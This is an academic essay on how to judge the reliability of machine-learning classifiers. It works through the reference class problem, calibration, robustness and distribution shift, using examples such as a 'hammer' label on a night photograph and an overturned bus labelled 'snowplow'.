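Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think the success of learned systems can justify beliefs even if nobody understands how the systems work, but deny that it can morally justify decisions with serious consequences for people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. A prisoner can't argue with the program or tell it about circumstances its inputs leave out. Smart and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest and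 overturn such a decision, and that somebody must be answerable for it. They recommend surrounding the program with carefully designed human procedures to make this possible.

Their argument would apply even if everyone agreed on the probability that a prisoner would reoffend, because an accurate prediction can still be an unfair reason to keep him in prison. A fair hearing can also end with a false belief about what he will do, so their requirements don't settle which success rate to use. Suppose the program relies on the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, and one prisoner objects that he has recovered from an addiction and has a job waiting for him. He is in effect arguing for a different reference class. A hearing lets him raise these facts, but the people conducting it may have no re-arrest figures for prisoners who share them.

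## Giving up a single objective probability

In 2007 Hájek argued that nothing has a single true probability under any useful interpretation of probability. If he is right, every probability is conditional on something, and a learned system has a separate reliability for each class it can be measured over. A prisoner who asks a hearing to use a different reference class may think the right class would reveal his one true probability of reoffending, and the person with the hammer photograph may think the same about the label, but on Hájek's view neither number exists.

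### Why changing the interpretation doesn't help

Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, because calculating a frequency requires a class to count over. Hájek replies that the other interpretations of probability either have the same problem or avoid it by giving no guidance.

The classical interpretation defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. For the hammer label, one could count two cases, right and wrong, and get 1/2. If the classifier has 1,000 possible labels, one could instead treat each as equally likely to be true and get 1/1,000. Someone has to choose how to divide up the cases, much as a frequentist has to choose a class. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. "The classifier output 'hammer'" may support the claim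 more strongly than "the classifier output 'hammer' at night", so the probability depends on which evidence is used.

The most permissive subjective interpretation requires only that a person's degrees of belief fit together. One person may then give the label a 3% chance of being right and another 97%, without either making a mistake. This avoids choosing a class, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what to believe. A stricter version requires people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, so they must choose between the 97% for "hammer" labels and the 81% for night photographs. Propensity theories divide in a similar way. Some tie a propensity to the frequencies that a repeated set-up would produce, so someone has to specify which features of the set-up must be repeated. Others define a propensity only as a tendency with a certain strength, which leaves it unclear why anyone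 should bet according to it. Hájek calls the versions that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories.

His solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define it as a ratio,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which makes sense only if B has a probability above zero. Hájek thinks conditional probabilities exist even where the ratio doesn't. Suppose someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. Given that the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator is a line with no area, so the ratio is 0/0.

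On this view, all three figures for Alfred at the rodeo can be correct, because each is conditional on a different fact about him. Reliability works the same way. It is a relation between a system f and a class S,

reliability of f over S = P(f(x) = y | x in S),

and asking for a classifier's reliability without naming a class is like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where.

Hájek accepts that this solves only half of the problem. It explains why there is no further fact about which probability is the real one, but Alfred's accuser still has to decide which of the three to act on. The natural advice is to use everything one knows about the case. For the hammer photographed at night, that means returning to the class with four members.

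### The chance of a sentence and the chance that it is true

Language models may seem to be an exception. Once developers stop changing a model's parameters, it is a fixed mechanism, and its decoder, the part that picks the words, gives each possible answer a definite chance. If it gives "1848" a 70% chance when someone asks about a treaty, that looks like a propensity of the model, regardless of the question's reference class.

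But this is the model's chance of producing a sentence. If the treaty dates from 1848, the model also has a 70% chance of answering correctly. Had the treaty dated from 1849, that chance would have been, for an identical model, whatever probability the decoder assigned to "1849". The chance of being right therefore isn't a property of the model alone.

An image classifier that always gives the same file the same label doesn't even have a random decoder. A propensity theorist could instead consider the whole process of photographing an object and labelling the photograph. A hammer in front of the camera tends to cause the label "hammer", so the classifier's sensitivity might be a propensity. But the user needs the probability that the photograph shows a hammer given the label, and the label has no tendency to cause a hammer to be there. This is a version of Humphreys's well-known objection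 that propensities run from causes to effects, while many useful probabilities run from effects to causes.

*The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve both Humphreys' problem and the reference class problem by combining Judea Pearl's approach to causation with decision theory. A causal model can supply the reverse probability if it includes the prior chance that a hammer is in front of the camera. But that chance is higher on a building site than in a bakery, so the modeller has to say which set-up the photograph came from, which seems to be the same as choosing a reference class.

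In 2017 Dawid surveyed the meanings of "individual risk" and distinguished accounts that start with groups from accounts that start with individuals. One way to get from groups to individuals is through exchangeability. A person treats some photographs as exchangeable if her probability for a sequence of right and wrong labels doesn't depend on their order. If she treats the new photograph as exchangeable with those labelled "hammer", she should normally end up close to 97%, but if she treats it as exchangeable with the night photographs, she should end up close to 81%. She can't use Dawid's statistical tools to decide which photographs it resembles in the relevant way, so she has to judge that herself.

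Multicalibration takes the opposite route, from individuals to groups. Dawid's theorem about agreement between forecasters supports this route only if the forecasters use the same information, because two forecasters with different information can both pass every check and still disagree. Dawid concluded that individual risk remains an elusive concept.

### Letting the context choose the process

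If reliability is a relation, people who call a belief "reliably formed" must leave one side of the relation unstated. The philosopher Mark Heller argued in 1995 that this is harmless. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) recounts his example of a car that almost always starts when he turns the key. This morning's start belongs to many types, such as starting in the morning and starting in normal conditions, yet he can tell his car from an unreliable one without a general rule for choosing among these types. Heller compares "the process that produced the belief" with "the cat", which could refer to many cats, although the one the speaker means is usually clear from the conversation.

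Two people could then seem to contradict each other about the hammer label and both be right. Suppose a belief counts as reliably formed if its process is right at least 90% of the time. A shop manager discussing "hammer" labels can call the belief reliably formed, while a night watchman discussing night photographs can deny it.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* objects that speakers can be mistaken about the facts. Ravonda looks through her window in normal conditions and believes that a postal worker is outside. The people discussing her wrongly think that conditions are abnormal, so her belief doesn't belong to the type they have in mind. The paper therefore uses the evaluator's purpose, instead of the conversation, to determine the relevant type. This is the type that best explains the belief for that purpose, even if nobody has noticed it. For example, suppose an impatient driver crashes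 at a roundabout where bad traffic has caused many crashes. A jury deciding who was responsible needs an explanation that mentions his impatience, while someone trying to improve the city's transport needs one that mentions the traffic.

This handles Ravonda's case better than Heller's version does. But according to the paper, there isn't always a formula leading from purposes to explanations, so someone could still judge the belief first and then choose the type to fit, a habit Conee and Feldman criticised. A purpose can also be clear without picking out a type. Someone who just wants to know whether the photograph shows a hammer has a clear purpose, but it doesn't favour either "hammer" labels or night photographs.

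### Reliability as surviving bets

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines reliability relative to the hypothesis class (the set of programs that training could choose from), the data, and a "Sceptic" who bets against the program's forecasts. Verma's essay *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* explains the betting in detail, treating a probability as a fair price. A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance is willing to buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

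A forecaster is internally coherent if their prices don't allow a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives the hammer label a 97% chance of being right because of what it says, and also an 81% chance because of the time of day. The Sceptic buys a ticket for 81p and sells it back for 97p, making 16p whether or not the photograph shows a hammer.

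External coherence concerns how well the prices fit the world. The Sceptic bets repeatedly, using only information available before each outcome, and the forecaster fails if the Sceptic's wealth can grow without limit. Verma imagines a forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance every day, in a place where it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. If the seasons are equally long, a Sceptic who knows nothing about them can't expect to profit, but one who does can profit by buying rain tickets all summer. If she starts with £1 and spends 60% of her money on tickets each day, her total grows by 60% on a rainy day and shrinks by 60% on a dry one. After 24 rainy days and 6 dry ones, she has 1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶, or about £325.

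Likewise, a classifier that reports 94% confidence in every label is calibrated for a Sceptic who sees only the reports. But a Sceptic who also knows the time of day can sell tickets for 94p at night, when they are worth 81p on average. Calibration is therefore relative to a class of tests. The conference paper takes this idea from multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability.

Short of certainty, a forecast seems to be good or bad only against opponents with a certain amount of information. One could object that only the evidence is relative. A Sceptic who knows about seasons has a better forecast than one who doesn't, so perhaps the true probability is the forecast that no Sceptic could beat. For a classifier, this brings back the trouble with Beebe's rule. The best-informed Sceptic looks at the photograph and sees what is in it, so the only prices that Sceptic can't beat are £1 and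 nothing.

Surviving the bets is limited evidence, however. Verma points out that, if certain widely held assumptions about computation are correct, a short program can produce a sequence of 0s and 1s that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A forecaster who gives every digit a 50% chance would survive any Sceptic with ordinary computing power, although the program determines every digit in advance. Verma worries that good benchmark results may similarly reflect weak tests. Rare classes are also hard to test. If a program reports 90% for night photographs labelled "hammer" and only 40% of those labels are right, a Sceptic could make an average of 50p on each ticket she sold. But only about one photograph in 2,500 is of this kind, so she would have few chances to bet and would take a long time to discover the opportunity.

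### Reporting a range

The Dutch book against the prices of 81p and 97p works because the forecaster will both buy and sell at each price. A more cautious forecaster could buy tickets at 81p or less, sell them at 97p or more, and refuse to trade in between. She then has a range of probabilities for the hammer label, from 81% to 97%, rather than a single one. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range, or more generally a set of probabilities, an imprecise probability.

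Such a range shows the conflict between the two classes, and sometimes it is enough for a decision. Suppose acting on the label gains £10 if the label is right and loses £30 if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile at any probability above 75%, and the whole range lies above that. If a mistake costs £90, the break-even point is 90%. Acting then has an expected gain of £7 at one end of the range and an expected loss of £9 at the other, so the range does not settle whether to act.

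The range may also be too narrow. The success rate in the overlap need not lie between the rates of the two larger classes, and in the developers' test it was 75% (three out of four). Suppose we know only that the class of "hammer" labels has an error rate e and that a share α of its members has some further feature. The members with that feature can't include more errors than the whole class, so their error rate is at most e/α. If e is 3%, the possible success rates are as follows.

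| Share of "hammer" labels with the further feature | Possible success rate in that part |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% to 100% |
| 25% | 88% to 100% |
| 10% | 70% to 100% |
| 3% or less | 0% to 100% |

In the test, the overlap was only about 1% of each larger class, which is why neither class's figure revealed anything about it.

Learning more about the photograph can therefore widen the range, an effect called dilation. Suppose half of the photographs labelled "hammer" came from each of two cameras, and nobody recorded errors separately for each camera. Before learning which camera took the new photograph, a user can give the rate as 97%. Afterwards she can say only that it is between 94% and 100%, whichever camera it was. If she keeps adding details without data on them, the range eventually runs from 0% to 100%. To give any narrower range, such as 81% to 97%, she must assume something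 about how the details affect errors.

### How wrong the learned distribution could be

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, use sets of probabilities without having to decide how wide those sets should be. They ask how far a program's learned distribution could change before its prediction changed. If the distribution could change a lot, they regard the prediction as reliable.

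Their method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a description f of the input. The program predicts the class that has the highest probability together with the given f. To disturb the learned distribution, they mix it with another one:

(1 − ε)p + εp*.

Here p* can be any distribution at all. When ε is 0 the set contains only p, and when ε is 1 it contains every possible distribution, so it says nothing. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some distribution in the set no longer makes that prediction the single best one. If d is the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best classes, each taken together with f, this works out as

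ε = d / (1 + d).

Suppose p(hammer, f) is 0.06 and p(mallet, f) is 0.01, and no other class is possible. The gap is 0.05, so ε is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The prediction is still hammer if less than that fraction of the learned distribution is replaced, even by a distribution in which every input is a mallet that fits this description.

Robustness isn't a probability of being right. In the example, the program gives "hammer" a probability of 0.06/0.07, or 86%. For a description that is a hundred times rarer, the two figures might be 0.0006 and 0.0001. The program's probability would still be 86%, but the robustness would fall to about 0.05%. This drop makes sense because a small change in the data could easily reverse a prediction about a rare kind of input. A robust prediction can also be wrong if the program learned something badly mistaken.

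Detavernier and De Bock tested their measures on artificial data with three classes and four features, using a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They ranked 1,000 predictions by robustness and by five common measures of uncertainty. They report that the robustness rankings continued to work well when training sets were small or came from a shifted distribution, while the uncertainty rankings got worse. This test is much simpler than classifying photographs with a neural network. Even without a probability, a hospital can use such a ranking to decide which predictions to check first. But to learn how often predictions with a robustness above 4% are right, it would have to count the correct ones in some group of patients.

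### Vague, but not empty

A reliabilist may be content with this. "Tall" also needs a comparison class, since someone tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, and it has no exact cut-off in either case. People still use the word to say true and informative things, and "reliable" could work the same way. A belief would be clearly justified if its process is reliable on every reasonable choice of class, clearly unjustified if it is reliable on none, and borderline otherwise. How reliable a process has to be is a further open question, which Laurence BonJour calls the threshold problem. *Reliabilism and Relativism* suggests that the evaluator's purposes may help answer it too.

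This is a good defence of the theory of justification, as long as something limits which classes are reasonable. Without a limit, nearly every belief would be borderline, because any output belongs both to classes in which most outputs are right and to classes in which most are wrong. Common sense rules out some classes, such as one made up of the hammer label and a thousand known errors. But it doesn't settle whether to use the class of "hammer" labels or the class of labels for night photographs, and if the threshold is 90%, those two classes are enough to make the hammer belief borderline. The defence also covers only whether a belief is justified, so it doesn't help an insurer who needs to know how likely the label is to be right in order to set a price.

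### Everybody's problem

The other reply is that rival theories face the generality problem too. The main rival is evidentialism, which says that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. Evidentialists usually add that a belief is well-founded only if the believer holds it because of that evidence. Comesaña argued in 2006 that saying what a belief is based on raises the generality problem again, so any theory that relies on well-foundedness has to solve it.

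Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues from a different kind of case. Sandra, a doctor, has to decide whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree that asks at most three questions. The tree classes Sam as high risk if his lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or below. Otherwise, it classes him as low risk if he is 62.5 or younger. If he is older, the classification depends on whether he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Sandra knows the tree is more reliable than doctors, so when it classes Sam as low risk, she seems justified in believing it.

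Sandra's justification relies on the success rate of a process type, "using this tree". Her act also belongs to many other types, and Bishop argues that an evidentialist must explain why this type is the one that counts, beyond the fact that Sandra chose it. He describes Paula, who does thousands of correct sums between noon and 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these by choosing the type "beliefs I formed between noon and five", which is extremely reliable. Paula can give an argument of the same form as the simple inductive one an evidentialist might offer for Sandra, that most of the tree's classifications are right and this is one of them.

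Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that these examples pose no such problem for some theories. An evidentialist could point out that Paula has more evidence than the success rate she mentions. She knows that her last few beliefs are daydreams rather than sums, and her evidence as a whole doesn't support them. This seems a good answer to the case of Paula, because any sensible person can see which difference matters. Evidentialists also need success rates only for some beliefs. When Smith sees a maple, she can be justified in believing it is one without knowing any statistics about her eyesight.

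With learned systems, however, evidentialists lose most of that advantage. A person who can't see the photograph has little reason to believe the label except the classifier's record. If she knows the developers' results, her evidence includes their conflicting figures for "hammer" labels and night photographs. An evidentialist has to say how strongly this evidence supports the label, and no single figure follows from it. Bishop's argument is therefore strongest for beliefs of this kind. It gives a reason not to abandon reliabilism for evidentialism, but neither theory gives her a single figure for how likely the label is to be correct.

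## Inputs unlike the training data

The developers' figures for "hammer" labels and for night photographs conflict, but both come from counted cases. For some inputs, nobody has counted any similar cases. One example could be the overturned school bus that a classifier labelled "snowplow" in a 2019 test by Michael Alcorn and colleagues. Suppose someone who can't see the picture reads that label, and the developers never tested the program on overturned vehicles. One could say either that the label had an unknown probability of being right, or that it had no such probability until someone chose a set of cases to count.

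### Where an input comes from

An input is out of distribution because of the source or mix of cases it came from, so inspecting the input may not reveal it. A picture of an overturned bus would be in distribution if it came from the same websites as the training pictures, even though such pictures are rare there. The same picture would be out of distribution if it came from a company that recovers crashed vehicles, where such pictures are common.

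Call the training source S and the new source T, and suppose that a share β of the pictures sent to the classifier comes from T. Then the probability that a picture of kind x came from the new source is

P(T | x) = β P_T(x) / [β P_T(x) + (1 − β) P_S(x)].

Suppose an overturned bus appears in 1 in 100,000 pictures from S and 1 in 100 pictures from the recovery company. If the company sends 1% of the pictures the classifier receives, a picture of an overturned bus has a 91% chance of coming from the company. If the company sends only 1 in 10,000, the chance is 9%. So whether this input is out of distribution also depends on the reference class.

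*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inputs from a new distribution and outliers, which may be rare inputs from the old one. Conversely, a very ordinary picture of a hammer can come from a new source.

### Three kinds of change

A new distribution can differ from the old one in its inputs, in the relation between inputs and answers, or in the possible answers. The inputs change if night photographs become more common while each photograph's right label stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. The relation changes if the same input now has a different answer, which Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls posterior drift. In February 2020, for example, an item with a certain sales record was probably on the shelf at the shops Instacart used, but by late March an item with the same record had probably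 sold out. The possible answers change if a classifier that has labels only for cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane, and none of its labels can be right.

The overturned bus belongs to the first kind, because it is still a school bus and the classifier has the label "school bus".

The kind of change can depend on how people describe the input, however. If Instacart's system had received the date as part of its input, every input from late March would have been new, and one could describe the same events as a change in the inputs. Whether an answer is new can also be unclear. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) wanted pictures of things for which a classifier had no label, so they compared two editions of the ImageNet collection. Earlier researchers had counted 360 categories in one edition but not the other. Many of these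 were old categories under new names, or broader or narrower versions of old categories, such as "ax" and "hatchet", and only 166 were left after checking.

Using a program can also change the data it later receives. Vandenburgh mentions research on how people change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works. If applicants learn that a lender's program favours a certain kind of bank account, more of them will open one, and the account may stop being a sign that they will repay.

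### A limit on the new error rate

The best-known theorem about changed distributions comes from Shai Ben-David and collaborators. It concerns a program h that answers yes or no, and a set H of programs that includes h. If error_S and error_T are a program's error rates under the two distributions, then

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The first term on the right is the error rate under the old distribution, which a held-out test estimates. The second is half of a divergence, d, between the two distributions of inputs. ½d is the largest difference, for any pair of programs in H, between how often the two disagree on inputs from S and how often they disagree on inputs from T. The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error, error_S + error_T, that any one program in H achieves. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if one rule gives the right answers under both distributions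 and H contains that rule.

To prove the theorem, let h* be the program with the lowest combined error on S and T. On inputs from T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S. On S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*) of the time. Adding these bounds gives the theorem, because error_S(h*) + error_T(h*) is λ.

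Suppose a program that reports whether a photograph shows a hammer had an error rate of 6% in the old test. If ½d is 8 points and λ is 3%, the program's error rate under the new distribution is at most 17%.

Suppose all the old photographs were taken by day and all the new ones at night. H might contain a program that always answers "hammer" and another that answers "hammer" for bright pictures and "not a hammer" for dark ones. These two agree on every day photograph and disagree on every night one, so ½d is 100%. The limit on the new error rate is then 6% + 100% + 3%, or 109%, which gives no information. The program might still work very well at night. The limit is loose whenever a program can easily tell the two sources apart, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and this is also when people most want to know the error rate.

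Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing any of the new answers. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes a related divergence as how well the programs in a set can distinguish the two sources, so one can measure it by training a program to tell them apart. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the limit is loose partly because ½d uses the worst pair of programs, and that a later theorem improves on it by requiring one of the pair to be the program in use. This improvement doesn't help at night, because a program that agrees with the classifier by day and disagrees with it at night would still make the term 100%.

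Nobody can estimate λ without some of the new answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David to explain that if λ is large, no program in the set does well under both distributions, and training on the old data alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the new data. The old data can't rule this out, because two possible worlds could have the same old data and the same new inputs but opposite answers for every new input. A program that learned only from the old data would give the same outputs in both worlds, so its error rates on the new inputs would add up to 100%, and in at least one world it would be wrong at least half the time.

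### Giving old cases new weights

If only the inputs have changed, developers can often correct the old success rate. They give each old test case the weight

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. In the earlier test of 10,000 photographs, the classifier was right on 94.7% of the 9,500 day photographs and 81% of the 500 night photographs. Suppose half of the new photographs come from the night. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each day photograph a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The corrected success rate is 87.8%, down from 94%.

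This correction makes the estimate less precise. Half of the weight now rests on 500 photographs, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,900 equally weighted photographs. The correction also works only if the new night photographs resemble the old ones in every other way that matters. If the old ones show streets and the new ones show building sites, the weights must account for that too.

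Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same weights can correct conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels with a guaranteed success rate. Developers set the cut-off at the lowest score for which the cases at or below it make up 90% of the total weight, not 90% of the cases. The total includes the weight of the new photograph, whose own score they treat as infinitely high. If 999 old cases and the new photograph each have a weight of 1, the cut-off is the 900th score, as before. But if the new photograph has a weight of 200, the total is 1,199, and 90% of that is about 1,079. The old cases' weights still add up to only 999, so none of their scores is high enough and the set must contain every label. This happens whenever the new photograph's weight is above 111, which means that photographs of its kind are more than 111 times as common in the new source as in the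 old one.

Multicalibration can survive a change of inputs without any new calculation. As before, q is the reported probability that an output is right, and c is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong output. If only the inputs have changed, then

average of (q − c) over T = average of w × (q − c) over S.

If q is right on average for day photographs and for night photographs, the right-hand side is zero for any weights that depend only on the time of day, so the reports stay right on average for every mixture of the two classes. Michael Kim and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 for more complicated weights. The list of classes has to be rich enough to describe how the inputs have changed, but nobody has to know in advance which change will happen.

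None of these methods works for the overturned bus. If the old source contains no such pictures, P_S(x) is zero and calculating the weight means dividing by zero. There is also no class of overturned vehicles on which anyone could have checked the reports. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states the general condition that every kind of input possible under the new distribution must also be possible under the old one. In practice, the estimate becomes very unstable well before the probability reaches zero, because a few old cases receive enormous weights.

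### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A program could avoid many of these errors if it could recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs when it is trained only on familiar ones. They considered collections of possible pairs, each made up of a source of familiar inputs and a source of unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable for a collection if one method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on every pair as its training data grow.

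Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect inputs from a new source for every possible pair of old and new sources. One reason is that both sources can produce the same picture. They also proved that detection can fail when the sources never overlap, if the detector's complexity is limited and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that removing the limit on complexity doesn't help. However many examples the detector has, there are gaps between them, and the new source might lie entirely in those gaps.

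Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions about the sources. If every new source is more than some distance τ from the old one, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an input from a new source, and it rejects fewer inputs from the old source as its training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable when the sources don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

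The distance τ resembles the radius that Buijsman needed to define similar inputs, and someone has to know it before the detector can use it. Unlike his radius, τ is a claim about the world that could be false, and the familiar examples can't confirm it because they include nothing from the new source. Fang and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, although detection can succeed when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style.

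Li and colleagues instead criticise what existing detectors measure. Some detectors check whether an input produces internal values far from those of the training examples, and others check whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither directly checks whether the input came from a new source. To show this, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require learning how cats differ from dogs, so the internal values for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

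In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They gave a simple classifier examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which real detectors don't have, but it still couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets using the networks' internal values. Restricting the distance-based detector to the internal features that best picked out a particular set of unfamiliar images improved its AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set made the detector worse on others, so developers would need to know which new source to expect before choosing the features. They also examined larger models, more data and combinations of several networks, and argue that none of these removes the mismatch.

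This criticism matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a label is right. A picture of a hammer from a new camera is out of distribution, but the label "hammer" may still be correct. If a detector accepts the picture because the classifier is confident, it wrongly treats the picture as in-distribution, but the user still gets a correct label. The harmful errors occur when the classifier is confident and wrong, as it was when it labelled the scooter "parachute".

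A change in a whole stream of inputs is sometimes easier to notice. Jafarzadeh and colleagues ran trials with 4,000 images each. In the first half of each trial, 1% of the images showed things the classifier had no label for, and in the second half this share rose to between 2% and 25%. Methods that compared the full distribution of the classifier's scores in each batch of 100 images detected the change much better than a method that tracked average confidence. Developers could use such methods to learn that accuracy has probably fallen, but a user would still not know which labels in the batch were wrong.

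### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Developers often have plenty of new inputs but no right answers for them. Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, developers can work out a program's accuracy on these inputs only if the old data and the new inputs together determine how the new inputs relate to their answers. Finding out how accurate an arbitrary program is would then be as hard as finding the best possible program.

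They illustrate this with a case in which two common assumptions lead to different error rates. In a simpler version, a program labels pictures of tools "hammer" or "mallet". In the old test, it labelled 45 of 50 hammers "hammer" but also 20 of 50 mallets, so it was right on 75 of 100 pictures. In a new batch of 100, it outputs "hammer" 85 times and "mallet" 15 times. Perhaps each label is as likely to be correct as before, or perhaps hammers have become more common and the program still labels each kind of tool at the same rates.

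| | Each label as trustworthy as before | Each tool labelled at the same rates as before |
|---|---|---|
| "Hammer" labels that are right | 59 of 85 | 81 of 85 |
| "Mallet" labels that are right | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Estimated accuracy | 72% | 87% |

Both estimates fit everything the developers have seen. The first assumes that all pictures with the same label are one kind of input and that only the mix of inputs has changed. The second assumes that only the mix of tools has changed, which researchers call label shift. To choose between these assumptions, the developers must look at some of the new pictures or know something about where they came from.

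Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method. Developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. They then use the share of new cases below the threshold to estimate the new error rate. If 6% of the old labels were wrong and 6% had confidence below 70%, the threshold is 70%. If 20% of the new labels fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. In tests with image and text classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The researchers accept that the method must fail for some changes. For example, the method would count the label "snowplow" as correct if the classifier was confident enough.

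### What happened in tests

Alcorn and colleagues made their images from three-dimensional models of objects, which they could turn to any angle. The classifier mislabelled 97% of possible poses, though it did well on the usual ones. Another network, ResNet-50, mislabelled 99.4% of the poses the first got wrong, so switching to it would hardly have helped.

The 97% figure gives equal weight to every angle, but real buses are nearly always upright. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 buses on the road has overturned, and that a classifier correctly identifies every upright bus but only 3% of the overturned ones. Its success rate over all buses on the road is then 99.99%. The experiment shows that a classifier can do very well on familiar poses and terribly on others, but it is old by the standards of the field, and the 97% shouldn't be applied to systems trained on later and more varied data.

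In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of old and new distributions and found that models that were more accurate on the old distribution were usually more accurate on the new one too. On many pairs, the results lay close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled the accuracies. Accuracy could still be much lower on the new distribution. But if a model with 80% accuracy on the old distribution gets 60% on the new one, and a model with 90% gets 75%, then one with 85% will probably get about 68%. Drawing the line requires knowing the right answers for some new inputs, so this method doesn't help with a source that nobody has tested.

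The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that the relationship was weak for some changes, including one between hospitals whose tissue slides differed. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the models with higher accuracy on the old distribution did worse on the new one. The Covid program that relied on the space above patients' shoulders suggests how this can happen. Suppose one program uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another also uses patients' position and is right 95% of the time on X-rays from the original two sources, but 70% of the time elsewhere. The program with the better held-out accuracy would be the worse one for a new hospital.

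Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular tests don't include changes of this kind. In these tests, a misleading feature remains useful enough that programs relying on it still do well. If they are right, accuracies that rise together in these tests are poor evidence that accuracies will rise together where a misleading feature stops working.

Models trained on much larger collections of data can do far better on some changes in input. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with text from the internet. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76%, the same as that of an older network, ResNet-101. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP was right 60% of the time and ResNet-101 25%. But CLIP's training data probably included many sketches, so these pictures may have been out of distribution only for ResNet-101. When a model has learned from a large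 part of the internet, it can be hard to tell whether a given input is unlike its training data. A good score on unusual pictures may therefore mean that the model can handle new kinds of input, or that its training data included similar pictures.

### An overturned bus labelled "snowplow"

Suppose that in the developers' test, the classifier output "snowplow" 200 times and was right 184 times, and no picture showed an overturned vehicle. The six approaches treat the label on the overturned bus as follows. (The first has two rows, because its supporters define process types in very different ways.)

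| Approach | Cases that count | Result for this label |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower types, using every relevant feature | The broadest class on which the program is always wrong | 0% |
| Narrower types, using the believer's mind | All beliefs based on the label "snowplow" | 92% in the test |
| Similar inputs | "Snowplow" labels and real snowplows among similar pictures | 0% or much higher, depending on the radius |
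| Intended use | Cases that the stated use includes | Depends on how common overturned vehicles are there |
| Many classes at once | Every listed class with enough data | The reported probability, which nobody has checked on such pictures |
| Indicators and robustness | No fixed set for indicators; nearby possible cases for safety | No probability, but the belief is unsafe |
| No single probability | Any class that someone names | A different rate for each class |

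In the similar-inputs approach, a larger radius can raise the success rate. Buijsman counts only cases where the program outputs "snowplow" or should have done so, which excludes upright school buses that it labels "school bus", however similar they are. Suppose that turning the overturned bus a little in various directions produces 100 more "snowplow" labels. All are wrong, so the success rate for a small radius is 0%. A larger radius might also include 300 pictures of real snowplows on snowy roads. If the program labels 276 of them correctly and misses 24, the rate rises to 276/(276 + 100 + 24), or 69%. Buijsman could reply that a bus on its roof isn't similar to a snowplow, but the two may be close together in the program's internal values.

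On the intended-use approach, whether a label is trustworthy can depend on where the system is used. A traffic authority might receive one overturned bus among every 1,000 pictures labelled "snowplow", which would hardly change the 92%. If 60 of the recovery company's 80 "snowplow" labels are on overturned buses, at most a quarter of its "snowplow" labels are right. Graham could still grant the belief his lower grade of warrant at the recovery company.

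Multicalibration gives no protection here. The program may report 92%, and that figure may be right on average for "snowplow" labels, for pictures of snow and for every other class on the list. A second model might report 40% for the same picture. The developers could reconcile the two if they had enough similar pictures with known answers, but they have none.

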